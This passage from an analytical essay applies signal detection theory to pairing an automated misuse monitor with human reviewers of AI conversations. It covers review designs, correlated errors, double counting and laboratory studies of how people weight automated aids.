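When this reviewer ignores the flag and judges each case independently, they uphold only 69% of true flags, along with 31% of false ones. Adding the reviewer to the monitor therefore loses 26 hits and removes 1,086 false alarms. If the monitor's cutoff is fixed, this helps only when a miss is less than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm.

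But the company could instead raise the monitor's cutoff. If it raised the cutoff until the monitor alone produced 485 false alarms, the monitor would still catch 63 cases, five more than the monitor and reviewer catch together. So raising the cutoff is a better way to reduce false alarms than using this reviewer, however the company weighs false alarms against missed cases.

A reviewer who gives the flag its correct weight dismisses it only when their own evidence favours innocence by more than 5.3 to 1. This reviewer upholds 98.5% of true flags and 88% of false ones. Adding this reviewer to the monitor loses about 1.3 hits and removes 191 false alarms, which is a net benefit as long as a miss is less than about 150 times as bad as a false alarm.

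When the reviewer is this much weaker than the monitor, restricting review to flagged cases sacrifices little detection. Correctly weighted open review would catch about two more cases than correctly weighted confirm-only review, but it would also raise about 125 more false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 65 false alarms, and the reviewer would have to read another 8,345 conversations.

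Showing the reviewer only flagged cases matters more if the reviewer is the better detector. Working alone, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 and a symmetric cutoff would catch 93 cases and raise 661 false alarms. If the same reviewer sees only this monitor's flags and applies the same cutoff, the pair catches 79 cases and raises 105 false alarms. The pair's d′ is 3.09, higher than the reviewer's or the monitor's, but the pair catches fewer cases than either would alone.

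Reviewers who see only flagged cases may change their cutoff, because the mix of cases is different. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy cases. In the study, without AI help, they caught 81% and cleared only 67%. They were more willing to call an image cancer, as they should be when cancer is more common. But the figures also imply that d′ fell from about 2.4 to 1.3, which a change of cutoff can't explain. One possible reason is that radiologists work differently when no patient depends on the answer.

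Misuse is more common in a reviewer's queue than in the full stream of conversations, but the reviewer may not notice, because 95% of the flags are still false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond less to alarms that are often false. A reviewer who reacts this way will dismiss more true flags, and in confirm-only review they can't make up for those misses by finding misuse in unflagged conversations.

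### When either "yes" is enough

The reviewer who ignores the flag is in effect applying a rule that both parties must say "misuse". Under the opposite rule, either party's "yes" is enough. Bartlett and McCarley trace both rules to a 1964 paper by Pollack and Madans. With independent errors, the either-suffices rule gives

pair's hit rate = 1 − (1 − h) × (1 − reviewer's hit rate)

pair's false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f) × (1 − reviewer's false alarm rate)

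For the same monitor and the reviewer with a d′ of 1, the pair's hit rate is 95% and its false-alarm rate is 42%. The pair catches 95 of the 100 misuse cases and raises 4,141 false alarms. That is 11 more hits and about 2,570 more false alarms than the monitor alone, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 234 times as bad as a false alarm. Here too the company would do better to move the monitor's cutoff, because the monitor alone could catch 95 cases with about 3,600 false alarms.

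Both rules give a combined d′ of 1.86. Each lets one party decide the outcome alone, even on weak evidence. A reviewer with a slight doubt can overturn a flag well above the monitor's cutoff under both-must-agree, and a slight suspicion is enough to flag a conversation that the monitor scored very low under either-suffices. Pollack and Madans nevertheless found that people working with an aid did worse than either rule predicts.

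These results would change if the reviewer and monitor tended to make the same mistakes, but *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits on the change. Under the both-must-agree rule, the hit rate is at least the sum of the two hit rates minus 1, which is 53% here. Under the either-suffices rule, the false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two false alarm rates, which is 47% here.

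Either-suffices also requires more reading: in this example, 8,345 conversations, five times as many as confirm-only review. The reviewer has to read only the conversations that the monitor didn't flag, since a flag is already enough to decide a case.

### Sending only the doubtful flags to a reviewer

If the monitor outputs a score, a company can set two cutoffs and send the reviewer only the cases that score between them. It treats cases below the lower cutoff as harmless and cases above the upper one as misuse, without human review. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models this arrangement for mammography, where the lower cutoff "rules out" cancer and the upper one "rules it in". Confirm-only review has only the lower cutoff.

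Adding an upper cutoff, above which the monitor's verdict stands without review, can turn a reviewer who worsens detection into one who improves it. Suppose this cutoff is two standard deviations above the middle of the harmless curve. Half of all misuse scores higher than that, but only 2.3% of harmless conversations do. The reviewer with a d′ of 1 reads the other 1,380 flagged conversations and, as before, judges them without taking the flag into account. Together, the monitor and reviewer now catch 74 cases of misuse and raise 640 false alarms, for a d′ of 2.15 instead of 1.86. The monitor alone would catch 69 cases at a cutoff that gave the same number of false alarms.

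This works because a strong flag is much better evidence of misuse than a weak one. Scores above the upper cutoff are 22 times as common in misuse as in harmless conversations, so a reviewer of modest ability should almost never overrule them. Scores between the cutoffs are only 2.5 times as common in misuse, so the reviewer's own judgment can improve the decision, and ignoring the flag loses little information. However, about 225 harmless users would face action without anyone having read their conversations, and preventing that is one of the main reasons to employ reviewers.

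*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) used simulated scores to study where to place the two cutoffs when reviewers can read only a limited share of cases. A little review sharply increased the share of "yes" decisions that were correct, but further review added little. The hit rate rose more gradually as people reviewed more borderline cases. So a small review team can be enough to correct false flags, but finding missed misuse takes many more hours of review.

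### Choosing the monitor's cutoff for the pair

Sorkin and Woods modelled the operator and the alerting system as two noisy channels with partly shared errors. In their model, the pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator's strategy interacts with the system's cutoff. They concluded that the best cutoff for the system alone is wrong for the pair.

Confirm-only review shows why. Suppose the reviewer upholds a share u₁ of true flags and a share u₀ of false ones. An extra false flag then adds only u₀ of a false alarm on average, and an extra true flag adds only u₁ of a hit. The formula for the monitor's best cutoff gains one term:

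shift in the monitor's best cutoff = (1/d′) × ln(u₀/u₁)

where d′ is the monitor's. Any reviewer who does better than chance upholds true flags more often than false ones, so the logarithm is negative and the monitor should flag more cases than it would if it worked alone.

The shift can be large. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff for the monitor alone is 1. Adding a reviewer with a d′ of 3 and a symmetric cutoff lowers it to −0.32. The monitor then flags 99% of misuse and 62% of harmless conversations, so it is mostly the reviewer who separates the two. Counting each miss as 99 false alarms, lowering the monitor's cutoff from 1 to −0.32 reduces the pair's total by nearly half, from 2,232 false alarms to 1,169.

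But the reviewer now has to read 6,286 conversations instead of 1,655, and the calculation so far doesn't include the effort of reading. The table adds a penalty for each flag the reviewer reads, as a fraction of the penalty for one false alarm.

| Cost of reading one flag | Best cutoff for the monitor | Flags to read | Misuse caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 | 6,286 | 92 | 413 |
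| 0.1 | 0.14 | 4,497 | 90 | 294 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2,323 | 83 | 149 |
| 0.86 | 1.00 | 1,655 | 79 | 105 |

The cutoff that is best for the monitor alone is also best for this pair only if reading a flagged case is 0.86 times as bad as a false alarm. The monitor should flag more cases if reading one is less bad than that, and fewer if it is worse.

Heavy workloads can also make reviewers less accurate. If reading 6,286 flags instead of 1,655 reduced this reviewer's d′ from 3 to 2, the total cost of mistakes would be 2,637, higher than if the company had left the cutoff at 1. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend considering the operator's workload when setting the system's cutoff. Wickens and Colcombe interpret Sorkin and Woods's analysis as showing that an operator and an alerting system may do better than the operator alone only when the system's false alarm rate is fairly low.

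Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments are a partial counterexample. Student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while watching a traffic display for possible collisions, helped by an imperfect alert. In one experiment, the alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and in the other it made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but with it they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. However, about half of the aircraft in these experiments were real conflicts, so most alerts were correct even at the lower cutoff. The pilots could also see traffic that had triggered no alert, whereas a confirm-only reviewer sees only flagged cases.

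A graded flag might help reviewers decide where to spend their time, but the evidence is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level of alert. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, found a benefit in a task closer to confirm-only review. Forty students flew a simulated aircraft and chose whether to acknowledge or ignore each engine alarm. Their decisions were more accurate with alarms that indicated the likelihood of a real fault, especially when faults were rare.

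### Adding checks on unflagged cases

A company can also keep confirm-only review for flagged cases and spend some staff time on unflagged ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this design for the main US food-assistance programme. The structure is the same as in misuse detection, although the targets were payment errors, many of them mistakes by officials, rather than misuse. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of total benefits will have to pay part of the benefits themselves.

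In the simulation's "AI-only" design, a language model reads every case file and flags possible errors, and a person checks every flagged case and no others. In the combined design, staff check the flags first and then make ordinary checks on unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model rates as riskiest. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI-only review brought 19 below 6% and combined review brought 26. Ordinary checks guided by the risk model, without AI flags, brought 25 below 6% but typically cost about seven times as much as combined review.

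The error records come from real government audits, but Chohlas-Wood assumed how well the AI and the reviewers perform. The AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, 80% of its flags are real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, while checking a flag takes five minutes. Chohlas-Wood also assumed which kinds of error the AI can detect. For example, it can detect a wage that an official copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

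Under these assumptions, AI-only review corrects at most 80% × 80% = 64% of detectable errors and none of the others. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions get below 6% when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | AI-only review | Combined review |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
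| Reviewers correct 60% of real errors flagged | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of real errors flagged | 21 | 27 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can detect more kinds of error | 27 | 27 |

For AI-only review, a less reliable AI has the same effect as less reliable reviewers, because only the product of the two rates matters. The kinds of error the AI can detect matter much more. Combined review depends less on the AI, since ordinary checks can find errors it missed. Reviewers' failures to correct real errors harm combined review more, because flagged cases are not searched further. Allowing ordinary checks on the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, though usually at a higher cost.

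The combined design's low cost depends on the assumption that most flags mark real errors. At five minutes per flag, with 80% of flags real, staff spend about six minutes per real error reviewed. If only 5% were real, as in the misuse example, they would spend about 100. The simulation also assumes that false flags do no harm beyond the time needed to check them, so its reviewers never change a correct payment.

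## Theory: when reviewer and monitor rely on the same evidence

The worked examples so far assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, among misuse cases and among harmless ones. This assumption is often false when both read the same conversation. For example, both can wrongly flag a menacing scene from a thriller or miss a careful attacker's bland question. A reviewer who shares the monitor's mistakes can correct few of them, and one who treats the monitor's agreement as independent confirmation can do worse than the monitor alone.

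### Where shared mistakes come from

Frequent agreement between a reviewer and a monitor doesn't prove that they tend to be wrong about the same cases, because two accurate detectors agree whenever both are right. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that independent errors are plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are mostly random slips. Errors aren't independent when the person and the model share systematic weaknesses, such as trouble with a particular group of cases.

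Amin and colleagues model the overlap with a pool of small, equally informative cues. The monitor and the reviewer each average some of the cues. Suppose the monitor uses 40 cues from a conversation and the reviewer uses 10. Since d′ grows with the square root of the number of cues, the monitor's d′ is twice the reviewer's, as in the earlier example with 2 and 1. The correlation between their evidence scores, ρ, is the number of shared cues divided by √(40 × 10), which is 20. So ρ is 0 if they share no cues, 0.25 if they share five, and 0.5 if the monitor uses all 10 of the reviewer's cues.

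For yes-or-no answers, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures "excess joint error", the share of cases that the reviewer and monitor both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. Of 1,000 misuse cases, a monitor with a d′ of 2 misses 159, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1, working alone, misses 309. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 49 cases. With a ρ of 0.5, they both miss about 97, so the excess joint error is about 5 percentage points. The reviewer would then catch just over 60 of the monitor's misses instead of 110.

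### How much a reviewer can add

If both parties report full evidence scores with correlation ρ, the best combined d′ is

√((d′H² + d′A² − 2ρ × d′H × d′A) / (1 − ρ²))

where H and A again stand for the human and the automated aid. With no correlation, this is the ceiling of √(d′H² + d′A²) given earlier. For a reviewer of 1 and a monitor of 2 with a ρ of 0.5, the top of the fraction is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 and the bottom is 0.75. The result is √4, or 2, which is exactly the monitor's own d′. The reviewer adds nothing.

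The combined d′ is highest when the reviewer's score is weighted by d′H − ρ × d′A and the monitor's by d′A − ρ × d′H. If d′H is 1, d′A is 2 and ρ is 0.5, the reviewer's weight is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. In general, the weaker party's score adds nothing when ρ equals its d′ divided by the stronger party's.

Now suppose the reviewer knows both abilities exactly but assumes that the errors are independent. The reviewer then gives the monitor's score twice the weight of their own, which would be right if ρ were 0. The combined d′ is

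(d′H² + d′A²) / √(d′H² + d′A² + 2ρ × d′H × d′A)

When ρ is 0.5, this is 5/√7, or about 1.89. The reviewer counts the 10 shared cues twice, once in their own score and again in the monitor's, and the pair now does worse than the monitor alone.

| Correlation ρ | Best d′ | d′ if the reviewer assumes independence | Misuse caught at best, of 1,000 | Misuse caught assuming independence, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
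| 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 868 | 868 |
| 0.25 | 2.07 | 2.04 | 849 | 846 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 841 | 828 |
| 0.75 | 2.14 | 1.77 | 857 | 812 |

The monitor alone catches 841. A reviewer who assumes their evidence is independent of the monitor's catches fewer than that once ρ exceeds about 0.31. In the cue model, this happens when the monitor shares more than six of the reviewer's 10 cues.

The best d′ rises again at a ρ of 0.75, but only because the reviewer's score gets a negative weight. When the two scores share most of their noise, an unusually high score from the reviewer suggests that the same noise has raised the monitor's score. To get this benefit, reviewers would have to treat their own suspicion as a reason to doubt the flag, which few people would do. The cue model also can't produce a correlation this high for these two abilities, since the reviewer has only 10 cues to share.

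A monitor that lists its evidence is more useful than one that only gives a score. With five shared cues, the best d′ from combining the two scores is 2.07. If the reviewer could see which cues the monitor had used and add only the five new ones, the pair would have 45 distinct cues and a d′ of 2.12.

If the monitor gives only a yes or no, double counting does less damage. At a ρ of 0.5, a reviewer who uses the two cutoffs that are right for independent errors catches 838 cases, three fewer than the monitor alone. Those cutoffs are so far apart that the reviewer rarely overrules the monitor. But the reviewer still can't improve on the monitor if the monitor's cutoff is the best one given how bad each kind of error is. Every score above that cutoff justifies action, and the score already reflects every cue the reviewer has, so the reviewer never has good reason to dismiss a flag.

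Correlated errors also make confirm-only review worse. If the reviewer gives the flag no weight and the errors are independent, the pair catches 58 cases and raises 485 false alarms in the batch of 10,000 conversations. At a ρ of 0.5, the pair catches 63 but raises about 965 false alarms, because the reviewer finds many of the same harmless conversations alarming. The pair's d′ falls from 1.86 to 1.63. With its cutoff raised to give the same number of false alarms, the monitor alone would catch 76.

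Shared false alarms matter most when true cases are rare. In Amin and colleagues' example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI repeats only one in 100 of the doctor's false alarms, and a patient who tests positive with both has an 83% chance of having the disease. If the AI repeated one in 10, that chance would fall to 33%, below the example's 50% threshold for treatment.

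Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, directly tested the effect of shared information. People watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm while doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored information that was independent, partially independent or dependent. Combined sensitivity fell as the information became more dependent. The alarm didn't always help more than it hurt, especially with dependent information, which Elvers and Elrif think is probably more typical of real life.

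### Under-weighting and double counting compared

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed these two mistakes formally as part of a study of radiologists. They describe a person's final judgment as

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + c × log(odds from the person's own evidence)

A person who combines the evidence correctly has b = c = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio of the AI's output conditional on what they already know. "Automation neglect" means that b is smaller than c, so the person under-weights the AI relative to their own evidence. "Signal dependence neglect" means that the person uses the likelihood ratio of the AI's output on its own, as if they had seen none of the same evidence.

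Their first proposition is that automation neglect alone never makes a person worse off than working unaided, as long as c is 1. This holds for every combination of evidence and however much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. In the proof, a person who under-weights the AI's output moves from their own view towards the correct one but stops short of it. If the output changes their decision, the correct judgment must also have crossed the decision threshold, so the change is justified.

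If b is above 1, the person can overshoot and change a decision they should have kept. A c other than 1 can also do harm, because the person then misjudges their own evidence after seeing the AI's output.

The second proposition is that, for any positive values of b and c, a person who ignores the overlap can be worse off with the AI's output than without it. For some combinations of evidence, the output adds little to what the person already knows, or points the other way, but the person still updates as if it were new information.

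Suppose a reviewer should act whenever misuse is more likely than not, and has read a conversation that leaves the odds at 3 to 1 against misuse. Flags are 5.3 times as common in misuse conversations as in harmless ones. If the monitor's errors are independent of the reviewer's, a flag raises the odds to 1.8 to 1 in favour of misuse, and the reviewer should act. A reviewer who gives the flag half weight multiplies the odds of misuse by only √5.3, or 2.3. That leaves them at 1.3 to 1 against, so the reviewer dismisses the flag. Dismissing it is a mistake, but this reviewer would also have cleared the case without the flag.

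Now suppose that passages the reviewer has already considered mostly triggered the flag, and that, given those passages, a flag is only twice as common in misuse as in legitimate use. The odds should still be 3 to 2 against misuse. A reviewer who ignores the overlap multiplies the odds by 5.3 anyway and bans a user they would have cleared without the monitor.

The second proposition shows only that such cases can exist. Whether they outweigh the cases where the AI helps depends on how common they are. Both propositions also compare the person with and without the AI's help, rather than comparing the pair with the AI alone.

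This choice of baseline explains the apparent conflict with the earlier result that under-weighting a strong monitor is harmful. In that example, the reviewer caught 691 of 1,000 misuse cases unaided and 823 when giving the flag half its correct weight, while the monitor alone caught 841. The flag helped the reviewer catch 132 more cases, as the first proposition implies, but adding the reviewer to the monitor meant that 18 fewer were caught. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI alone outperformed aided radiologists even in a range of cases where its help had improved their judgments.

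Whether double counting makes detection worse also depends on the baseline. At a ρ of 0.5, a reviewer who assumes independence has a d′ of 1.89 with the strong monitor, which is far above the reviewer's unaided 1 but below the monitor's 2. If the monitor's d′ is only 0.5, the same mistake gives a combined d′ of 0.94, which is below the reviewer's unaided 1.

The two mistakes can partly cancel out or compound each other. If the reviewer also halves the weight on the weak monitor's score, the combined d′ rises from 0.94 to 0.98, because the best weight for that score is zero. Halving the weight on the strong monitor's score lowers d′ from 1.89 to 1.73, because in that case the reviewer's own score should get zero weight.

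Amin and colleagues calculated the average effect of double counting for people who estimate a quantity and are penalized by the square of their error. If a person already has fewer than half of the AI's cues, they always do better with the AI than alone. If they have more than half, the AI makes their estimates worse unless its ability exceeds a certain threshold.

For example, suppose the person already has two thirds of the AI's cues, and the knowledge everyone starts with is worth as much as the person's own cues. An AI with fewer than about 0.67 times as many cues as the person makes the person perform worse. If it has between 0.67 and 1.1 times as many, the pair does better than either alone. Above 1.1, the AI should work alone. If the person already has more than three quarters of the AI's cues, the pair is never the best option, however able the AI is.

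They conclude that a good enough AI will always do better alone than with a person who double counts, assuming that people never learn to allow for the overlap. In the same model, someone who uses the AI's output perfectly always improves on both the AI and their own unaided judgment, as long as they have some cues the AI lacks. Improving the AI doesn't by itself remove the overlap. If it improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that people already have stays roughly constant.

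### No combining rule is safe without knowing the joint pattern

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a reviewer and monitor can do badly together even if the reviewer knows how reliable each probability is and follows a sensible rule for combining them. They assume that each party's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that of the cases to which it gives a 75% chance of misuse, 75% are misuse. They also assume that a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or no, and that every mistake counts equally.

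By the theorem, a rule is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the worse of the two parties only if it, in effect, always follows the same party. The only exception is when the other party is completely certain. Averaging the two parties' probabilities and following the more confident party both lack this guarantee.

The following invented batch of 18 conversations illustrates why.

| Conversations | Monitor's probability of misuse | Reviewer's probability of misuse | Average | Truth |
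|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 54% | Harmless |
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 54% | Harmless |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 67% | Misuse |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 67% | Misuse |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 88% | Misuse |
| 6 | 75% | 100% | 88% | Misuse |

The monitor and the reviewer are both calibrated. The monitor assigns a 33% probability of misuse to three conversations, one of which is misuse, and 75% to eight, six of which are misuse. The reviewer's figures are the same. Working alone, each classifies a conversation as misuse if the probability is above 50%, and each makes three mistakes.

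Averaging makes four mistakes, because it classifies all four harmless conversations as misuse. Following whichever party's estimate is further from 50% makes the same four mistakes. In this batch, every conversation that one party rates at 75% and the other at 33% is harmless. Calibration guarantees that 75% of the conversations a party rates at 75% are misuse on average, but it doesn't guarantee that rate among the ones where the other party disagrees.

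The proof generalises this by showing that, for any rule that sometimes overrules each party, there is a set of cases in which it does so at the wrong times. The exception is when a party is certain, because a calibrated judgement made with 100% confidence is always right. In this batch, a rule that follows the monitor unless the reviewer is certain makes only two mistakes.

Each pair of probabilities in the table always goes with the same truth, so a person who knew this joint pattern could use a rule based on the pairs that would make no mistakes. According to Peng and colleagues, other methods can succeed if the predictions are independent, or if there is data on how the parties' predictions and the true answers go together. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a method that uses such data to learn the correlation between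 human and machine from past cases.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. It also depends on counting yes-or-no mistakes. If the penalty is the squared error of a probability estimate, averaging never does worse than the less accurate party. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with other penalties, which could include the unequal penalties for misses and false alarms in misuse detection.

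Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a less extreme kind of ignorance. Their decision maker knows how often the AI's estimates resemble their own, but is unsure how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. If the person knew the full joint pattern, any new information in the AI's output would help. Under uncertainty, a guaranteed improvement on the person alone requires

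largest possible shared error < (weakest possible link between AI and truth) × (share of the person's signal that is noise)

where covariances measure both the shared error and the link to the truth. If half of the variation in the person's signal is noise, the shared error has to be less than half as large as the AI's weakest possible link to the truth. A skilled person, whose signal contains little noise, can therefore tolerate very little shared error. Negatively correlated errors always meet the condition as long as the AI has some minimum link to the truth, but Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between people and language models on two forecasting benchmarks.

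A company could learn the joint pattern for its own monitor and reviewers, but not from confirm-only review alone. Under that system, reviewers don't judge unflagged cases, and the records for flagged cases show what the reviewer decided, not whether the decision was right. The company would need to use a more reliable method to establish the truth for a sample of flagged and unflagged cases.

### Knowing when the monitor is wrong

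In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (1989), Lehner, Mullin and Cohen argue that considering advice is useful only if a person can tell when the advice, or their own judgment, is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the person should either always accept the advice or always ignore it.

In one example, an aid is right 70% of the time and its user is right 60% of the time unaided. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half, but can't tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left, and so is right only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is lower than that of the aid or the user alone.

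If the user instead accepts 70% of correct advice and only 30% of wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than the user alone but worse than the aid. On the same assumptions, the user would have to accept about 78% of correct advice and reject the same share of wrong advice to match the aid. A user who can predict their own success 70% of the time reaches 74% accuracy by deciding in advance whether to work alone or accept the advice. The 74% figure assumes that the choice takes no time and that the aid's errors are independent of the user's.

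Lehner and colleagues were writing about expert systems, where a problem may have many possible answers. In misuse review, rejecting the monitor's verdict means giving the opposite one, so a rejection is right exactly when the monitor is wrong. If the monitor is right in 84% of cases, rejections improve accuracy only if the reviewer's rejection rate is more than 5.3 times as high for wrong verdicts as for correct ones.

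When the reviewer and the monitor rely on the same evidence, whatever misled the monitor is likely to mislead the reviewer too. Lehner and colleagues therefore doubt that decision aids should imitate human experts. Amin and colleagues likewise recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

Reviewers can also look for evidence the monitor doesn't have. Suppose a reviewer with 10 cues, all of which the monitor has already used, gets time to find 10 more. The reviewer's own d′ rises from 1 to 1.41. The pair's best d′ stays at 2.00 if the new cues come from the same transcript and the monitor has already used them, but rises to 2.14 if they come from the account's history, which the monitor has not used.

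## Laboratory experiments on detection with an automated aid

When a monitor detects misuse better than its reviewer, the two together can do worse than the monitor alone if the reviewer gives its flags too little weight. Giving flags too much weight is harmful when the reviewer is the better detector. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied which of these mistakes people make. Their experiments mostly show people giving too little weight to good automated aids, and sometimes too much to worthless ones.

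### How the experiments measure the weight on the flag

In a typical experiment, each person sorts a long series of images or numbers into two categories. The experimenters made the items, so they know the right answer for each one. They also programmed the aid, which stands in for the monitor, so they know how often it is right. Each person does part of the task alone and part with the aid's verdict shown for every item, which is equivalent to open review.

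The unaided trials give the person's own d′. The experimenters then split the aided trials by the aid's verdict and work out the person's cutoff in each group:

cutoff = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The result is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the two bell curves. A negative value means the person says "yes" on weaker evidence. Comparing the gap between the two cutoffs with the warranted gap shows how much weight the person gives the flag.

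### Orange and blue dots

Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 study included three experiments on detection with an automated aid, with 113 people recruited at Flinders University in Australia. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the color that was the correct answer. Participants imagined they were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral.

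The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. It based each verdict on a random number that depended on the true color but not on the particular pattern of dots, so its mistakes were independent of the person's. Participants learned from the instructions that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, whose verdict appeared just before the image. After every answer, they were told whether they had been right.

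People judged about 84% of the images correctly without the aid and about 90% with it. They would have scored about 93% by copying the aid every time.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven benchmark models. These are the same rules for combining two detectors that the earlier theory applied to a monitor and a reviewer. Each model uses the person's unaided d′ (d′H) and the aid's d′ (d′A) to predict how well the two will do together. For example, if the pair combines their full evidence and weights it equally, the predicted d′ is (d′H + d′A)/√2. The table shows the average results across all three experiments.

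| How the pair decides | Predicted d′ | Prediction minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Combine full evidence, weighted by ability | 3.7 | +1.00 |
| Combine full evidence, weighted equally | 3.6 | +0.92 |
| Use the two correct cutoffs | 3.4 | +0.69 |
| Say "orange" if either one does | 3.2 | +0.46 |
| Always follow the better detector | 3.0 | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | 2.8 | +0.11 |
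| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 2.4 | −0.27 |

The observed d′ was about 2.7 with the aid and 2.2 without it. (Converting the average hit and false alarm rates directly gives slightly lower values, 2.6 and 2.0.) People therefore did better with the aid than without it, but worse than the aid alone. Only the coin toss predicted a lower d′ than people achieved with the aid.

Assuming that people follow the aid in 93% of disagreements gave the closest prediction, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use this rule as a rough forecast. But people were probably not following it, because it implies a much larger difference between the cutoffs a person uses after each of the aid's two verdicts than appeared in the experiments.

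Two other descriptions fitted the answers about equally well. In one, people have two cutoffs that are too close together. In the other, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however strong their own evidence is. The second description fits the data only if those shares are spread evenly across people, from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people had no common tendency, so they tentatively preferred the two-cutoff description.

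The fitted cutoffs were −0.54 after "orange" and +0.60 after "blue", when the best values were −1.19 and +1.19. That is a weight of about 0.48. For a person with a d′ of 2.2, the effect on 1,000 "orange" verdicts, of which about 67 are wrong, would be:

| Cutoff after "orange" | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Best (−1.19) | 31 | 10 |
| Fitted (−0.54) | 48 | 47 |

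At the fitted cutoff, the person corrects more of the aid's mistakes than an ideal partner would, but overturns almost as many of its correct verdicts. The break-even weight for this person and aid is about 0.45, so a steady weight of 0.48 would give a d′ of about 3.05, just above the aid's.

The real pairs did worse than that, so a weight that is too low on average doesn't fully explain their results. The average d′ would also fall if the weights varied between people or from one image to the next, or if people looked less carefully at the image after seeing the aid's output.

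A later study supports the idea that people use an aid differently from one case to the next. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge from numerical readings whether a signal was present. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their cutoff too little and sometimes defer to the aid. Someone who defers ignores their own evidence, even when it is strong enough to justify overruling the aid.

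### Better aids and harder tasks

If people made full use of an automated aid, they would get the full benefit of any improvement to it. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested this with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's detection and the 60% aid didn't. Measured against the best possible use of each aid, however, people were close to ideal with the 60% aid and very inefficient with the better ones. We would expect this if people largely disregarded all three aids, because that is nearly the best strategy when an aid is nearly useless.

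*Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied task difficulty as well as the aid's reliability, with 127 participants. Aided performance was below the ideal in every condition. It fell furthest short with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. The study attributes this to people increasing their reliance on the aid too little when it improves or when their own task becomes harder.

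The theory explains why a hard task causes trouble even with the same aid. If the aid is right 93% of the time, a person with a d′ of 2 should put their cutoffs 1.29 standard deviations either side of the midpoint, and a person with a d′ of 1 should put them 2.59 either side. With the wider cutoffs, the second person would dismiss only about 2% of the aid's false flags and 0.1% of its true ones, and so would almost always copy the aid. Someone who moves their cutoffs by the same distance in both tasks gives the flag only half as much weight in the harder one.

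Reviewers most need a misuse monitor when the conversation is hardest to judge. If they behave like these participants, they will use the monitor worst in those cases.

Combined performance was lower still in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), where people looked for knives in X-ray images with a 93% reliable aid. The coin-toss rule came closest to their results. Under that rule, the pair's hit and false alarm rates are each halfway between the person's and the aid's, so a weaker person paired with a good aid always does worse than the aid alone.

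### Worthless warnings

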